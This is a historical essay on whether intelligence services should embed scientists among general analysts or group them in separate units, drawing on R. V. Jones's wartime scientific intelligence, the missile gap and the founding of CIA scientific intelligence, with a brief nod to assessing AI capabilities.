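# Embedded specialists and separate technical units in intelligence capability assessment, from 1939 to the assessment of AI

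## What has to be decided, and the arrangements available

An intelligence estimate is a written judgement for decision-makers, based on incomplete evidence, of what a foreign power can do or is likely to do. The American form, the National Intelligence Estimate, dates from the autumn of 1950. The government's intelligence agencies agree a common text and issue it with any dissents. Many estimates depend on scientific and technical intelligence, which covers foreign science, technology and weapons. Officials have long quarrelled over which parts of that field count as "scientific" and which as "technical". Few of the people who write estimates are scientists or engineers, so they need help with this material.

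An intelligence service that employs scientists has to decide whether to spread them among the general analysts, under the same managers as everyone else, or group them under a technical head of their own. The problem goes back at least to 1939, when the British Air Staff gave its intelligence branch a physicist, R. V. Jones. *Scientific and Technical Intelligence Analysis*, a 1975 article by the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) analyst Robert Clark, describes Jones as the first scientist to work for an intelligence service. Governments have rearranged their specialists many times since, and those that now want to know what AI models can do face the same choice.

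### How an estimate is made

The work starts with gathering information (collection), which many services keep separate from deciding what it means (analysis). Clark listed six sources that a technical analyst uses: photographs, intercepted signals, human sources, foreign publications, the results of research at home, and the basic laws of physics. Few officers think of home research or physics as intelligence, but an analyst can learn from them what someone has already done and what anyone could do. Technical judgement matters even at this stage, because collectors who do not know what is significant will not look for it. The Intelligence Science Board, which advised the head of the American intelligence agencies, pointed out in *The State of Science and Technology Analysis in the Intelligence Community* (2004) that a plant making biological weapons uses much the same equipment as a drug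 factory, and that it takes a trained eye to catch the small differences.

*The Case for a Holistic Intelligence*, a CIA paper of the mid-1970s by Lloyd Jordan, divides analysis into stages. The first is "building block" research, in which specialists sort fragments of information into studies that each cover a single subject. In the 1950s, for example, CIA scientists worked out how the Soviet Academy of Sciences organised and staffed its departments. Other analysts then combine such studies to answer a particular question, and the national estimate combines their answers in one paper.

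The CIA's *How National Intelligence Estimates Are Made*, written for lay readers when John McCone was Director (1961 to 1965), describes the fixed procedure for that last stage. Officials preparing a policy for the President or the National Security Council asked for an estimate. The Office of National Estimates, a CIA office of mostly generalist estimators, then wrote the terms of reference, a list of questions that resembled an exam for someone who had studied the country for four years. The agencies divided the questions, with the State Department taking politics and economics, the armed services military matters, and the Atomic Energy Commission its own field. Their researchers wrote contributions, which the Office turned into a draft. Where the contributions conflicted, the Office chose the position it thought the Director should take.

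The draft then went back to the agencies, whose representatives met to go through it word by word. A short paper took an afternoon, and a hard one could take twenty or more day-long sessions. The representatives could call in experts to brief them. Anyone who still objected wrote a footnote of dissent, and the heads of the agencies considered the text at their weekly meeting before it went to its readers.

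A specialist can influence a paper made in this way at several stages, but some matter much more than others. Specialists can write contributions, but they have no control over how much is kept in what the CIA called a thin document. Helping to frame the terms of reference may matter more, since agencies do not write contributions on questions that nobody asked. In the agencies' meetings, the representative does the arguing and the specialist gives evidence. When a crisis left only hours, the CIA cut the procedure to drafting and approval, and a specialist who was not already sitting with the drafters would have had little say.

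The Office of National Estimates closed in November 1973, according to Sherman Kent, the historian who ran it from 1952 to 1967. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2010) describes the same sequence of terms of reference, draft, coordination and approval by the agencies' heads, now under a National Intelligence Council of senior analysts and outside experts. The drafting has changed, however. Several analysts from different agencies now write the first text, according to the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates*, so a technical specialist can in principle be one of them.

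The CIA's account also sorted the contents of an estimate by how knowable they were: facts the agencies knew, facts a foreign power had hidden and the agencies could only estimate, and things nobody could know, chiefly future events. In Kent's words, in *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (1994), estimating "is what you do when you do not know". The CIA maintained that dissents almost always concerned the unknowable, and that agencies seldom disagreed about hidden facts.

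Specialists can disagree even about a plain physical fact. Clark described the dispute over the SS-8, a missile that the Soviet Union began testing in 1961. Air Force analysts decided that it was very large and CIA analysts that it was small, and by the middle of 1962 neither side could look at the evidence objectively. An independent committee had to break the deadlock, and the dispute ended only in 1964, when the missile appeared in a Moscow parade and turned out to be small. Both sides had specialists, so adding more would not by itself have settled the question.

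### Capability and intention

Estimators distinguish what a foreign power can do from what it means to do. Abbot Smith, a senior CIA estimator in the 1950s, borrowed the concept of a capability from military doctrine in *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence*. He defined it as a course of action that lay within a foreign nation's power and would affect American security if the nation took it. In the narrower sense used for weapons, a capability assessment is a judgement of what a weapon, programme or system can do. Smith thought that officers could learn to assess capabilities by method, whereas predicting what a nation will do rested partly on luck and "divination". He also separated gross capability, which ignores any opposition, from net capability, which takes it into account. China's ability to send 150,000 troops into Indochina was a gross capability. Whether they could win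 there against other powers was a question of net capability, which was usually what policy-makers wanted to know.

Suppose a rival tests a new long-range missile. An engineer can work out how far it will fly from radar tracks, radio signals and the laws of motion. An economist can help estimate how many the rival will build by looking at its factories, its skilled labour and the other programmes that compete for them. Analysts of the country's politics and military thinking assess whether the rival will ever fire it. A President who asks "how dangerous is this missile?" wants one answer that combines all three assessments.

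The "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961 shows how far off an estimate can be when several of its parts are uncertain. Soviet engineers tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, and in December the American agencies estimated that the Soviet Union might have up to 500 of them in place by the middle of 1961. Raymond Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, gives the actual number for 1961 as four. He traced the error to uncertainty about the test results, how many missiles Soviet factories could make, and whether Soviet leaders meant to build as fast as possible. With little evidence on any of these, the estimators leaned towards the worst case, which they thought prudent.

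One piece of technical evidence that might have helped was a long pause in Soviet missile tests in 1958 and 1959. Air Force intelligence took it to mean that the missile worked and that deployment had begun, while the CIA, the Army and the Navy correctly suspected unsolved problems. But the pause alone was not enough to estimate the number of missiles, which was low partly because Soviet leaders chose to wait for a better missile than the bulky first model. An engineer could explain why they might wait, but could not know that they would. New information, mostly satellite photographs, settled the matter. In September 1961 the agencies made what they called a "sharp downward revision" in a supplementary estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), published by the State Department's Office of the Historian.

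Technical findings also affect judgements of intention. Clark wrote that once analysts know a weapon's characteristics, the enemy's tactics and strategy for it "follow naturally". One of his examples was missile accuracy, measured as the radius of the circle within which half the warheads should land. A Soviet missile accurate to within a quarter of a nautical mile was almost surely meant for American missile silos, and one no better than half a mile was probably meant for cities. This is a fair inference, but a weapon's characteristics seldom narrow its possible uses to just one. Analysts were supposed to be able to tell from the range of the Soviet Backfire bomber whether its targets lay in Europe or in the United States, but Clark despaired of anyone ever proving that the Soviets did not intend it for American targets, however ill-suited it was to the job.

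Published assessments still mix the two kinds of judgement. *USA luureagentuurid toetavad Trumpi välispoliitilisi seisukohti* (2026), a report by the Estonian public broadcaster ERR on that year's American threat assessment, says the assessment found that the number of foreign missiles able to reach the United States would rise from about 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, and that China was unlikely to attack Taiwan in the coming year. The missile figure concerns capability, but projecting it to 2035 requires assumptions about what several governments will decide to build.

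Somebody must also choose which capabilities an estimate will mention, since any large country has far more than a readable paper can list. Smith's colleagues left out those they thought improbable or unimportant. Smith wanted specialists and generalists to debate which ones were important, because an expert can see significance in what looks trivial to others but can also exaggerate a detail that common sense would put in proportion. If he was right, a specialist who takes part in that debate contributes more than one who only answers questions sent from another building.

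### Four arrangements

In the embedded model, specialists work inside the teams that collect intelligence or write general assessments, and they report to the heads of those teams. A rocket engineer might sit with the analysts of Soviet policy and help write everything they produce on missiles. In a separate unit, specialists work together under a technical head and supply or issue their judgements collectively. The CIA's Office of Scientific Intelligence (1949–1980) was one such unit.

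A coordinating committee is a standing group of specialists from several agencies that agrees a common technical position. Its members keep their jobs at their own agencies and meet to compare evidence. The American agencies had such committees for atomic energy and for guided missiles. The remaining arrangement is to use outside advisers or laboratories, people with careers in universities, companies or government research. They may write a single paper or stay for years. The Intelligence Science Board described one American programme that had completed 95 such projects in four years, and another that hired university staff for up to 130 days a year.

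In practice, organisations combine these arrangements. An American estimate of Soviet missiles in the 1960s could draw on a separate unit's contribution, a committee's agreed figures and consultants' opinions. The Office of National Estimates, which Jordan called a preserve of historians and political scientists, also borrowed a few engineers and scientists for limited periods.

It also matters what a separate unit is separate from. The usual meaning is separate from the generalists who write the estimates. A unit may also be separate from the collectors, and then it has to fight for information. Clark observed that the more important the subject, the harder it was for an analyst to get intelligence on it, largely because officers guarded their best material from colleagues who might take the credit. A unit may also be separate from the people who design weapons for its own side. Those designers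 know most about the subject, but American missile experts held up a correct assessment of the SS-6 missile for years because they assumed that Soviet engineers would build as they did. A group of specialists can easily be close to the designers and far from the generalists, or the reverse.

### The case for and against each

Jordan argued for mixing disciplines from the start. Analysts who work apart, he argued, make different assumptions and use sometimes incompatible methods, so that by the time their work reaches the estimators it is virtually impossible to combine. He thought the national estimates showed this, because they too often took up each aspect of a problem in turn. His evidence that mixed teams do better was thinner, and came mostly from academic successes such as game theory. He was disappointed by his CIA example, a joint study of the Soviet space programme in the early 1960s.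 The Office of Scientific Intelligence assigned physical, natural and social scientists and engineers to it, but they did not interact enough to produce a joint analysis. Assigning specialists to the same project, or presumably seating them together, is therefore not enough to ensure that they work together.

Scientists object to embedding because they fear that specialists will lose their skill and that their team will overrule them. Clark held that a first-rate technical analyst needs years of work on a subject with every available source, which is hard to get in a team that must also answer the day's general questions. An embedded specialist is also often alone. The Intelligence Science Board found that the agencies frequently had a single expert on a technical subject, so nobody could propose a different assumption. The Board was describing a shortage of experts, but spreading the few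 across many teams would isolate them further. A lone engineer whose manager prefers another reading of the evidence has no technical superior to appeal to.

Specialists in a separate unit have colleagues who can catch their mistakes and a chief who can take a disagreement to the top. The usual complaint about such units is that nobody listens to them. The Board warned that even with a thousand new technical analysts, the other analysts would not necessarily know how to use them or notice when a problem had a technical side. It wanted general analysts trained to recognise such problems and to know whom to ask.

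Such a unit may also assess an adversary's capabilities without considering its intentions. According to Garthoff, American estimators between 1946 and 1952 wrote one series of papers on whether the Soviet Union intended war and another on its capacity to attack. The capability papers assumed the worst case without considering how likely war was, so readers had to weigh the alarming possibilities for themselves. Generalists and military officers wrote these papers, so the mistake is not unique to scientists, but a unit assigned to assess only hardware is prone to it.

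Another problem is monopoly, because if one unit employs everyone who understands a subject, no one outside it can check the work. The Board's remedy was competitive analysis, in which two groups reach independent findings, though it conceded that this costs money and needs enough experts to staff both. The SS-8 dispute shows a risk of this remedy, because the agencies already had two rival groups and the rivalry hardened each group's position.

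Committees can settle such disputes before they reach the reader. The CIA disliked badly split papers because they left policy-makers to resolve the agencies' disagreements, which it thought its own officers could do much better. But committee members may trade away real doubts to agree on a text, or speak for their employers. During the missile gap, the Air Force, which was then building America's own intercontinental missiles, consistently gave the highest figures for Soviet missiles. The Army and Navy gave much lower ones, though all three worked from broadly the same evidence.

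Outside advisers know the current state of their science and are independent of any team's manager, but Clark distrusted them. He wrote that experts can close their minds in their own field more readily than other people, and that companies on contract feel obliged to find something. One company arrived to begin a study and asked, "What is it that you want us to prove?" The Intelligence Science Board objected more mildly that scientists rarely think about how an enemy might misuse their work and do not know foreign cultures well enough to ask the right questions. It suggested bringing in leading scientists for about two years to work alongside the agencies' own analysts, then letting them return to their laboratories and keep their security clearances.

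One member of the Board's task force wanted to go much further. During the Cold War, he argued, the two superpowers' defence ministries had funded most of the world's research, and collectors could see large missiles and test sites. By 2004 most research was commercial and global, and secret intelligence would supply only a small part of what was needed to judge a technical threat. He therefore wanted these judgements to come mainly from the country's scientists, perhaps under the President's science adviser, with the intelligence agencies adding what their collectors had found. He acknowledged that estimates based on what is technically feasible, with little evidence of what a rival is doing, had exaggerated threats before and wasted a great deal of money, but he expected governments to have to use them anyway.

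## Britain, 1939 to the early 1950s: one scientist on the Air Staff and the case for a single scientific intelligence organisation

R. V. Jones would have opposed leaving such judgements to a country's leading scientists. He thought they were a valuable source of information about foreign weapons but poor judges of it, because they tended to assume that if they had failed at something, everyone else had too. He formed this view during the Second World War, and it became his main argument for a single scientific intelligence organisation to serve the army, the navy and the air force.

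### One man without a secretary

Jones was an Oxford physicist who had worked from 1936 to 1938 on an infrared detector for night fighters. Early in 1939 a committee of scientists under Henry Tizard, which had sponsored British radar, asked the intelligence services whether Germany had radar too, and they could not say. The committee wanted a scientist inside Air Staff intelligence to find out what was wrong. The Treasury objected, and Jones did not take up the post until 11 September 1939, eight days after Britain declared war.

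Jones described the months that followed in a 1947 lecture, which the CIA later reprinted as *Scientific Intelligence*. The files held only vague hints of new German weapons. Then, in early November, an anonymous informant sent the British naval attaché in Oslo a report on German technical work, which mentioned two kinds of radar, a large rocket and an experimental station at Peenemünde. Many officials thought the Germans had planted it, reasoning that no one person could know so much. Jones decided to trust it, and most of it turned out to be correct.

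A month later he wrote his first paper on how to organise scientific intelligence. In 1947 he recalled asking for one organisation to serve the whole defence system. In a paper printed in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Air Intelligence* (1997), he remembered proposing a scientific section in each of the three service intelligence directorates and another in MI6, the Secret Intelligence Service. The two versions may describe the same plan, since several sections can answer to one chief. The difference matters because in 1945 the government adopted something very like the 1997 version, and Jones resigned.

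Both forms of the plan failed. Tizard supported it, but a senior scientist at the Admiralty opposed it, and in February 1940 the Admiralty vetoed even a single assistant for Jones, saying there was "not enough work to justify the employment of two people". Tom Bower later found the minute in the public records, so the evidence for this episode does not depend on Jones's memory.

### Why he wanted one organisation

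Some of Jones's reasons were practical. Many weapons concerned at least two of the services, so three separate staffs would study the same radar or the same rocket. Scientists were also scarce in wartime Britain, and one organisation would probably need fewer of them than three staffs would.

His other reasons came from his idea of how intelligence works. He compared an intelligence service to a human head, with cameras for eyes, radio listeners for ears and a brain that connects what they pick up. Somebody has to notice that a shadow on an air photograph, a fragment of a decoded message and an agent's sketch all concern the same object. This is most likely to happen in one mind, so Jones wanted as few people as possible, all as able as possible, under one leader.

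In British intelligence, inter-service sections collected information and the intelligence branches of the separate services interpreted it. Information came in sorted by source and had to go out sorted by subject, and Jones blamed most of the system's difficulties on that changeover. Nobody was responsible for developing new sources, since each collecting section handled only the kind it had been set up for and the analysts had no authority to collect. The analysts also never met the agents and pilots who risked their lives for the information, so they felt less of a duty to see that somebody acted on it. Jones worked alone at first, so he had to both collect and analyse, and he found this so useful that he kept the two jobs together once he had a staff.

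Jones gave examples in a later lecture, published by the Royal Air Force Historical Society (1987). Before the war, no British agent reported either of two German radio aerials, each a hundred feet high and mounted on a turntable three hundred feet across, although one stood only a few miles from the Dutch border. The radio interception service, which was expert at picking up messages, missed the transmissions of a German coastal radar for seven months, until one of Jones's officers took a receiver to the south coast in February 1941.

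Analysts who could direct the collection of intelligence did better. Jones's staff guessed that a small new radar, the Würzburg, would stand beside larger sets they had already found, so they searched photographs of those sites and spotted a speck near Bruneval on the French coast. A pilot photographed it at low level, and in 1942 British paratroopers landed there and dismantled the radar.

However, there are good reasons to keep collection and analysis apart. An officer who has briefed an agent or asked for a dangerous flight has a stake in believing the result, and Jones did not address this objection in his lecture. His preference for a tiny staff was also risky, because by late 1940 he carried so much in his head that one bomb could have ended the work. He pointed this out to his superiors, and in November they let him recruit his friend Charles Frank, a fellow scientist.

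The rest of Air Intelligence was moving towards specialisation for its own reasons. Sebastian Cox, an official RAF historian, describes the change in the same volume as Jones's late paper. At the start of the war Air Intelligence had a separate section for each foreign country, covering everything from aircraft factories to airfields. This made little sense once Germany held most of Europe. The sections had no agreed definition of an airfield, and one of them listed five times the true number. During 1941 the branch regrouped its people by subject, with scientific intelligence as an assistant directorate under Jones. The airfield example is good evidence for grouping specialists by subject, but it comes from a single service and is weak evidence on whether the three services should have shared one unit.

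### The expert as a source

Jones's strongest argument was about the experts who designed Britain's own weapons. Officials assumed that the leading British radar scientist was the best person to interpret reports of a German radar. Jones called this assumption the worst obstacle he had faced and answered it fully in a later article, *The Scientific Intelligencer*.

The laws of nature are the same in every country, so a British expert who experiments on radio waves learns something about what German radio engineers can do. In that sense he is an agent who spies on nature, and Clark later counted physics and home research among an analyst's sources in much the same way. Like any other agent, he can be wrong. When his opinion conflicts with the photographs, the intercepts and the prisoners' statements, somebody has to re-examine all the evidence, including his, and decide which to believe if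 the conflict remains. The expert cannot do this fairly because his own evidence is in dispute, and a general intelligence officer cannot follow the physics. Jones concluded that the decision belonged to scientists who were independent of the weapons laboratories and experienced in intelligence.

Jones also tried to explain why able people made such confident mistakes. Physics had advanced by assuming that certain things are impossible, such as sending a signal faster than light. He called these assumptions "principles of impotence", and thought that a scientist whose experiment had failed was tempted to invent another such principle. British laboratories had spent eighteen years looking for materials that could detect infrared light at longer wavelengths. They had tried lead sulphide, but had found nothing that worked beyond about 1.8 microns. In 1944 Jones's section proved that the Germans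 had lead sulphide cells that worked at 3.5 microns. The Germans made the same kind of mistake with radar. They thought centimetre wavelengths were impossible to generate until they recovered a British set from an aircraft.

The value of an expert's advice depends on what his own side has achieved. If both countries have a weapon, the expert is an excellent guide to the enemy's version. If Britain has it and the enemy may not, the intelligence officer has to search everywhere the enemy might be working on it to prove that the enemy does not have it. The most dangerous case is a weapon that the enemy has built and British scientists have failed to build, because the people ministers trust most will say that it cannot exist.

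One of his examples came from German radar stations in 1942. Photographs showed two large dishes at each station, one of them surrounded by three searchlights. Jones inferred that this dish followed the British bomber and the other followed the German fighter sent to intercept it. British radar experts said that the second dish was a spare, as it would have been in Britain, and that separate sets could not plot two aircraft accurately enough to bring them together. The difficulty was real, but German engineers had overcome it by building far more accurate sets.

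The argument shows persuasively that weapon designers should not be the only judges of a rival's weapons, but not that the judges must form a unit of their own. A scientist on a general analysis team could weigh an expert's opinion against a photograph equally well, provided his superiors listened. Jones wanted a separate organisation partly because its members would have to overrule eminent people, and he thought this required scientists of comparable ability with a chief of their own. The argument also relies on examples that Jones chose himself. He admitted that the experts alone had sometimes been right, but he did not say how often.

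### The beams and the rocket

In the first half of 1940 Jones collected hints that German bombers could find their targets at night by radio. A captured document mentioned a system for bombing blind, and in March prisoners referred to something called Knickebein. In June the British intercepted a message indicating that a formation of Heinkel 111 bombers had the equipment. Because the British knew what radio sets the Heinkel 111 carried, Jones could work out the frequencies Knickebein must use. Engineers at Farnborough, the RAF's research establishment, had also noticed that the bombers' blind-landing receiver was much more sensitive than landing required. Jones concluded that the Germans aimed two radio beams to cross over the target, and that over London the crossing area would be little more than half a mile wide.

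An acknowledged authority on radio waves saw the same facts and argued that Jones must be wrong, because waves that short could not bend far enough round the earth for a bomber over England to receive a signal from a transmitter in Germany. He offered another explanation, which did not fit the intelligence but nearly got a flight to look for the beams cancelled. Churchill, by then Prime Minister, ordered the search to go on. On the night of 21 June an RAF aircraft found the beams at the frequencies and in the place expected. When the night raids on London began, the British had enough jammers to disrupt the system, and many bombs fell in open country.

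The case closely fits Jones's argument, because the expert stated a supposed law of nature and a simple test refuted it. However, correct intelligence did not always protect Britain. The British identified the frequencies of the more accurate system that replaced Knickebein, but they measured one part of its signal wrongly, and their jamming did not work until almost the end of the year. Coventry was the first city the Germans attacked with the new system.

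The rocket took much longer. In 1943 British aircraft photographed an object at Peenemünde about 45 feet long and nearly 6 feet wide. British rocket experts knew only rockets that burned cordite, a solid explosive, inside a steel case. The whole case had to withstand the pressure of the exhaust, so it weighed about as much as the cordite. A cylinder of that size, half steel and half cordite by weight, would weigh 80 to 95 tonnes depending on its exact width, and the experts estimated 80 tons. They assumed a warhead of about 10 tons, because a rocket that heavy would be pointless with a much smaller one. The calculation was sound, but it depended on the assumption that the rocket burned cordite.

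Other experts thought that so large a rocket was impracticable and that the Germans had staged a hoax. Jones reasoned that the Germans would stage such a hoax only if nothing important was at Peenemünde, because it would invite the British to bomb the site. He then found evidence of the site's importance in a German Air Ministry clerk's circular about petrol coupons, which knowledge of rockets would not have helped anyone find. The circular's address list seemed to rank experimental stations by importance, and it put Peenemünde above several that the British knew to be important.

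In June 1944 a test rocket crashed in Sweden. Air intelligence engineers examined the pieces and reported that two liquids had fed the combustion chamber, and that one of the pumps seemed to be lubricated only by the liquid passing through it. Jones remembered from elementary textbooks that machines for liquefying air were lubricated the same way, and concluded that the liquid was oxygen. A rocket with pumped liquid fuel needs a strong combustion chamber but only thin tanks, so it can be far lighter than one that burns cordite.

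Jones used this fact to test the agents' reports. The British had hundreds of reports about the rocket, many of them invented. Only five mentioned liquid oxygen, and all five gave low weights for the rocket and its warhead. Jones told the War Cabinet to expect 12 tons with a 1-ton warhead, while the experts still said that a rocket that light was impossible. The first rockets fell on England that September. Jones claimed that none of his figures was more than 10 per cent out.

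Jones's method was better than that of the experts, who had treated their own design as the only possible one. But he reached the correct estimate only a few months before the attack, after physical evidence from a crashed rocket became available. By then ministers had faced the 80-ton figure for about a year, despite having an independent scientific unit.

### What the unit missed, and what it owed to one man

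Jones's section also made mistakes. It noticed that each launching site for the V-1 flying bomb had a fuel store in two separate halves, and wrongly concluded that the bomb had a rocket motor driven by hydrogen peroxide and a permanganate. The Germans used these chemicals only in the launching catapult. The bomb ran on ordinary low-grade fuel and arrived at the site with its tank full. The error made no difference to British operations.

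In his 1986 lecture Jones admitted that intelligence had been slow to detect German night fighters with guns that fired upwards into the bellies of bombers. His own section dealt with radar and another with aircraft armament, and he thought each might have left the matter to the other, as partners at doubles tennis both leave a ball that falls between them. He thought the greatest failure was over nerve gas, which British intelligence heard of in 1940 but did not recognise. Weapon experts at Porton, the British chemical warfare research station, assessed the reports, and Jones suspected that they had judged them by what Porton itself had managed to make. If he was right, this is the nearest thing to a comparison between the two arrangements, and the one he opposed, assessment by weapon experts, did worse. But the comparison is his own, and British scientists might have missed nerve gas under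 any arrangement.

For decades historians relied almost entirely on Jones's memory. Goodchild (2013), in *R. V. Jones and the Birth of Scientific Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Exeter, checked Jones's memoirs against the wartime documents. He concluded that scientific intelligence involved many more people and organisations than Jones's account suggests, and he thinks Jones greatly exaggerated his own part. Lilie Weaver, an RAF officer, reviewed *A Most Enigmatic War*, the book that grew out of the thesis. She names the prisoner interrogators, the radio interception service, the radar laboratory and the codebreakers among those who shared in work for which Jones took the credit. Goodchild still largely agrees with Jones about organisation, including that scientific intelligence belongs at the centre of the intelligence community instead of in the separate services.

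The beams of 1940 are weak evidence for any particular way of organising scientific intelligence, because no such organisation existed at the time. Jones was, however, well placed to see many kinds of evidence. He sat with MI6's air section, among the collectors, and he knew the codebreakers at Bletchley Park, where he had gone to search old files after a mistranslated speech by Hitler caused a scare about a German secret weapon. He also had a patron in Frederick Lindemann, later Lord Cherwell, who had introduced him to infrared research at Oxford and was close to Churchill. At 28 Jones attended a Cabinet meeting on the beams. Another scientist with the same evidence but no such patron would probably have lost the argument, and the flight to search for the beams would probably not have gone ahead.

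Jones acquired a staff and a title in 1941, and Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, invited him to come to him directly if the normal channels failed. Jones said he never needed to while Charles Medhurst ran air intelligence. Even so, Jones and his allies pressed for at least six months to use Window, strips of metal foil that confused German radar, and got approval only after a meeting with the Prime Minister in 1943. Jones held that the test of an intelligence service in war was whether it persuaded commanders to take the right countermeasures. By that test, his success depended heavily on access that a formal structure could not guarantee to a successor. This was a reason to give the head of scientific intelligence formal authority, but it also meant that Jones's record could not show how well a unit would perform under someone else.

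### The committees of 1945

In January 1945 the Joint Intelligence Committee, on which the heads of British intelligence sat under the Chiefs of Staff, received a report called "The Intelligence Machine". *1945 Organisation* (Schaefer, 2024) calls it the first serious British attempt to plan intelligence as a complete peacetime system. Scientific intelligence went to a smaller body. According to *British Intelligence, Strategy and the Cold War, 1945–51* (Aldrich, 1992), which draws on official files, the Admiralty proposed a subcommittee that spring under the physicist P. M. S. Blackett. Its other members were Jones, the naval intelligence scientist Edward Gollin and Charles Ellis of the War Office.

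In a paper submitted in May, Jones warned his colleagues against copying wartime arrangements, because in peacetime there would be no captured documents or prisoners. Britain would depend on agents and intercepted signals, and in 1945 MI6 controlled both. Jones believed that the people who interpret information should work alongside those who collect it, so he wanted scientific intelligence inside MI6.

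Blackett preferred to put the scientists near the people who used their work. Under his plan, each service's intelligence department got a scientific section, whose head would keep in touch with research programmes. MI6 also got a scientific adviser. The four advisers would meet as the Joint Scientific Intelligence Committee, and a Joint Technical Intelligence Committee would work in parallel. The plan was reasonable in that the services would have to design the countermeasures. But it tied the advisers to the research establishments whose judgement Jones distrusted. It also drew a formal line between scientific and technical intelligence, similar to the division across which Jones's section had lost track of the upward-firing guns.

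In practice the scientists worked away from both their sources and their readers. The government housed the service sections together in Bryanston Square, far from the ministries. They shared a shabby building there with a new bureau for topographic and economic intelligence. The services came to treat the sections as a dumping ground for misfits. The two committees had rotating chairmen, so no one had the time or the standing to improve matters. Aldrich concludes that the files support Jones, who called the reorganisation a disaster.

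In February 1946 Jones applied for a chair of physics at Aberdeen, with Churchill's strong support, and on 31 May he sent the Air Ministry a nine-page letter of resignation. He left despite a promotion to Director of Intelligence. Hayward (2000), in *Catalogue of the papers and correspondence of Reginald Victor Jones CH FRS*, attributes his departure to unhappiness with the plans for post-war scientific intelligence.

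### Reform, and Jones's return

In March 1947 Stewart Menzies, the head of MI6, also told the Chiefs of Staff that he was worried about the weakness of scientific and technical intelligence. That November Air Chief Marshal Douglas Evill, whom the Chiefs had asked to review British intelligence, reached a similar conclusion. According to the document archive History Commons, he recommended expanding and reorganising the Joint Scientific Intelligence Committee. Officials agreed to rebuild it under a new chairman, but first had to find out whether anyone suitable would take the job.

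The committees were only one cause of the weakness. *Intelligence Attlee and the Brook Report* (2018), an article on the British government's history blog, quotes Evill calling the lack of information "very disturbing". The Foreign Office had banned intelligence operations against the Soviet Union during the war, and afterwards assessments relied mainly on reports from the embassy in Moscow. Britain's codebreakers had little success with high-level Soviet messages in the late 1940s. A better organisation would have had the same thin evidence, though it might have done more to find new sources, which Jones considered part of the job.

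Reform was slow. Francis Crick, the physicist who later helped to discover the structure of DNA, attempted some changes in 1948. The CIA set up its separate Office of Scientific Intelligence in 1949, but in November of that year the Chiefs of Staff were still considering a report on the *Location of Scientific and Technical Intelligence Organisations* (1949). An undated official paper, also in the History Commons archive, proposed a scientific intelligence directorate under the Ministry of Defence, which would take instructions from the Chiefs of Staff through the Joint Intelligence Committee. The directorate would have covered certain military applications as well as the sciences, blurring the line between scientific and technical work.

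Official and historical accounts differ on how much had improved. A government report on the progress of Evill's recommendations, summarised by History Commons, found that the gathering of intelligence on scientific research had been adequately improved. Aldrich describes continuing disarray, so bad that Churchill, Prime Minister again, recalled Jones in 1952 to overhaul the system. The recall is hard to reconcile with the report's finding, though Churchill also had a long-standing regard for Jones. By Aldrich's account, Britain did not appoint a single authoritative director of scientific intelligence with a seat on the Joint Intelligence Committee until that year.

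Jones got something close to the post he had wanted since 1939, but two important parts of scientific intelligence lay outside it. One was atomic intelligence. In 1945 Sir John Anderson, who directed the British side of the atomic project, had moved it to the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Supply to match the American system and make co-operation easier. Atomic co-operation with the United States lapsed in 1946, and the work then had no coherent direction. The paper proposing a directorate had called the position "far from satisfactory" but accepted that atomic intelligence might have to remain an exception. The other was the interception of radar signals, which Jones's own officers had pioneered on the south coast in 1941. After the war it went to GCHQ, the codebreaking organisation, whose staff, in his opinion, never understood how much it differed from intercepting messages.

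Hayward describes Jones's return as "a largely unsatisfactory experience". Jones went back to Aberdeen at the end of 1953. Atomic intelligence stayed separate from the rest of defence intelligence until 1957, when it passed to the topographic and economic bureau that had once shared the building in Bryanston Square.

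## The United States, 1946 to 1952: taking the scientists out of the general analysis office

The United States ended the war with nothing like Jones's section. *The Office of Scientific Intelligence, 1949-68* (Weber 1972), an internal CIA history by a man who had briefly run the office, describes American scientific intelligence in those years as an offshoot of weapons research. The one exception was a branch of the Manhattan District, the army's atomic bomb project, which tried to find out whether Germany was building a bomb.

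In 1946 President Truman set up the Central Intelligence Group, which became the CIA the following year. The Group's second Director, General Hoyt Vandenberg, put political, economic and scientific analysis into a single Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE). The scientists had their own branch, so this was not quite the embedded model, but the branch answered to the head of a general office.

### Bush's board and a failing office

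The branch's most demanding customer was Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had directed American war research and now chaired the Joint Research and Development Board. The board planned the services' research and needed to know what Soviet engineers were working on. In January 1947 Bush and Vandenberg signed an agreement on scientific intelligence, but it did not satisfy Bush. When Vandenberg's successor, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, suggested replacing the agreement in 1948, Bush agreed, but complained that the agency had never really begun to meet the board's needs. Weber thinks the board's persistent prodding may have been the most important outside pressure for a separate office.

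The general office's troubles had little to do with science. Ludwell Montague, who had managed its output in 1946 and 1947, gave four reasons for them in *General Walter Bedell Smith as Director of Central Intelligence* (1971), another internal history. ORE had no clearly defined mission, no experienced and forceful head, and mostly poor staff, and the intelligence branches of the other departments obstructed it. Montague wrote that while ORE was recruiting towards the 2,000 people Vandenberg had planned for, "any body able to reach the door was admitted".

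The American case is therefore weak evidence against placing scientists in a general office, because the office they left was a bad one and its political and economic analysts soon left it too. In November 1950 the CIA moved the drafting of national estimates to the new Office of National Estimates, and it broke up the rest of ORE at about the same time.

### Two inquiries

Two groups reviewed American intelligence in 1948. One was a committee under Ferdinand Eberstadt, part of the Hoover Commission on reorganising the government. After hearing from Bush's board, the committee said it was "particularly concerned" about scientific and medical intelligence. In the passage that Weber quotes, it called for "far greater efforts" but did not say where in the organisation the scientists should work.

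The National Security Council commissioned the other review from three men outside the government: William Jackson, Mathias Correa and Allen Dulles, who later became Director of the CIA. The State Department's *Introduction* to the documents of the period traces the idea to James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, and to a general feeling that American intelligence had achieved little for the money spent on it.

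Dulles and his colleagues reported on 1 January 1949 that there was "an obvious need for more centralization of scientific intelligence", with the CIA as the natural centre. Where centralisation was impractical, they wanted committees like the existing one for atomic energy. They expected the CIA's scientific branch to be the government's chief evaluator of scientific intelligence and the main source of guidance for collectors. The branch could not employ a leading scientist in every field, but they thought a moderate-sized, high-quality staff could do the normal work and borrow specialists from Bush's board and the Atomic Energy Commission.

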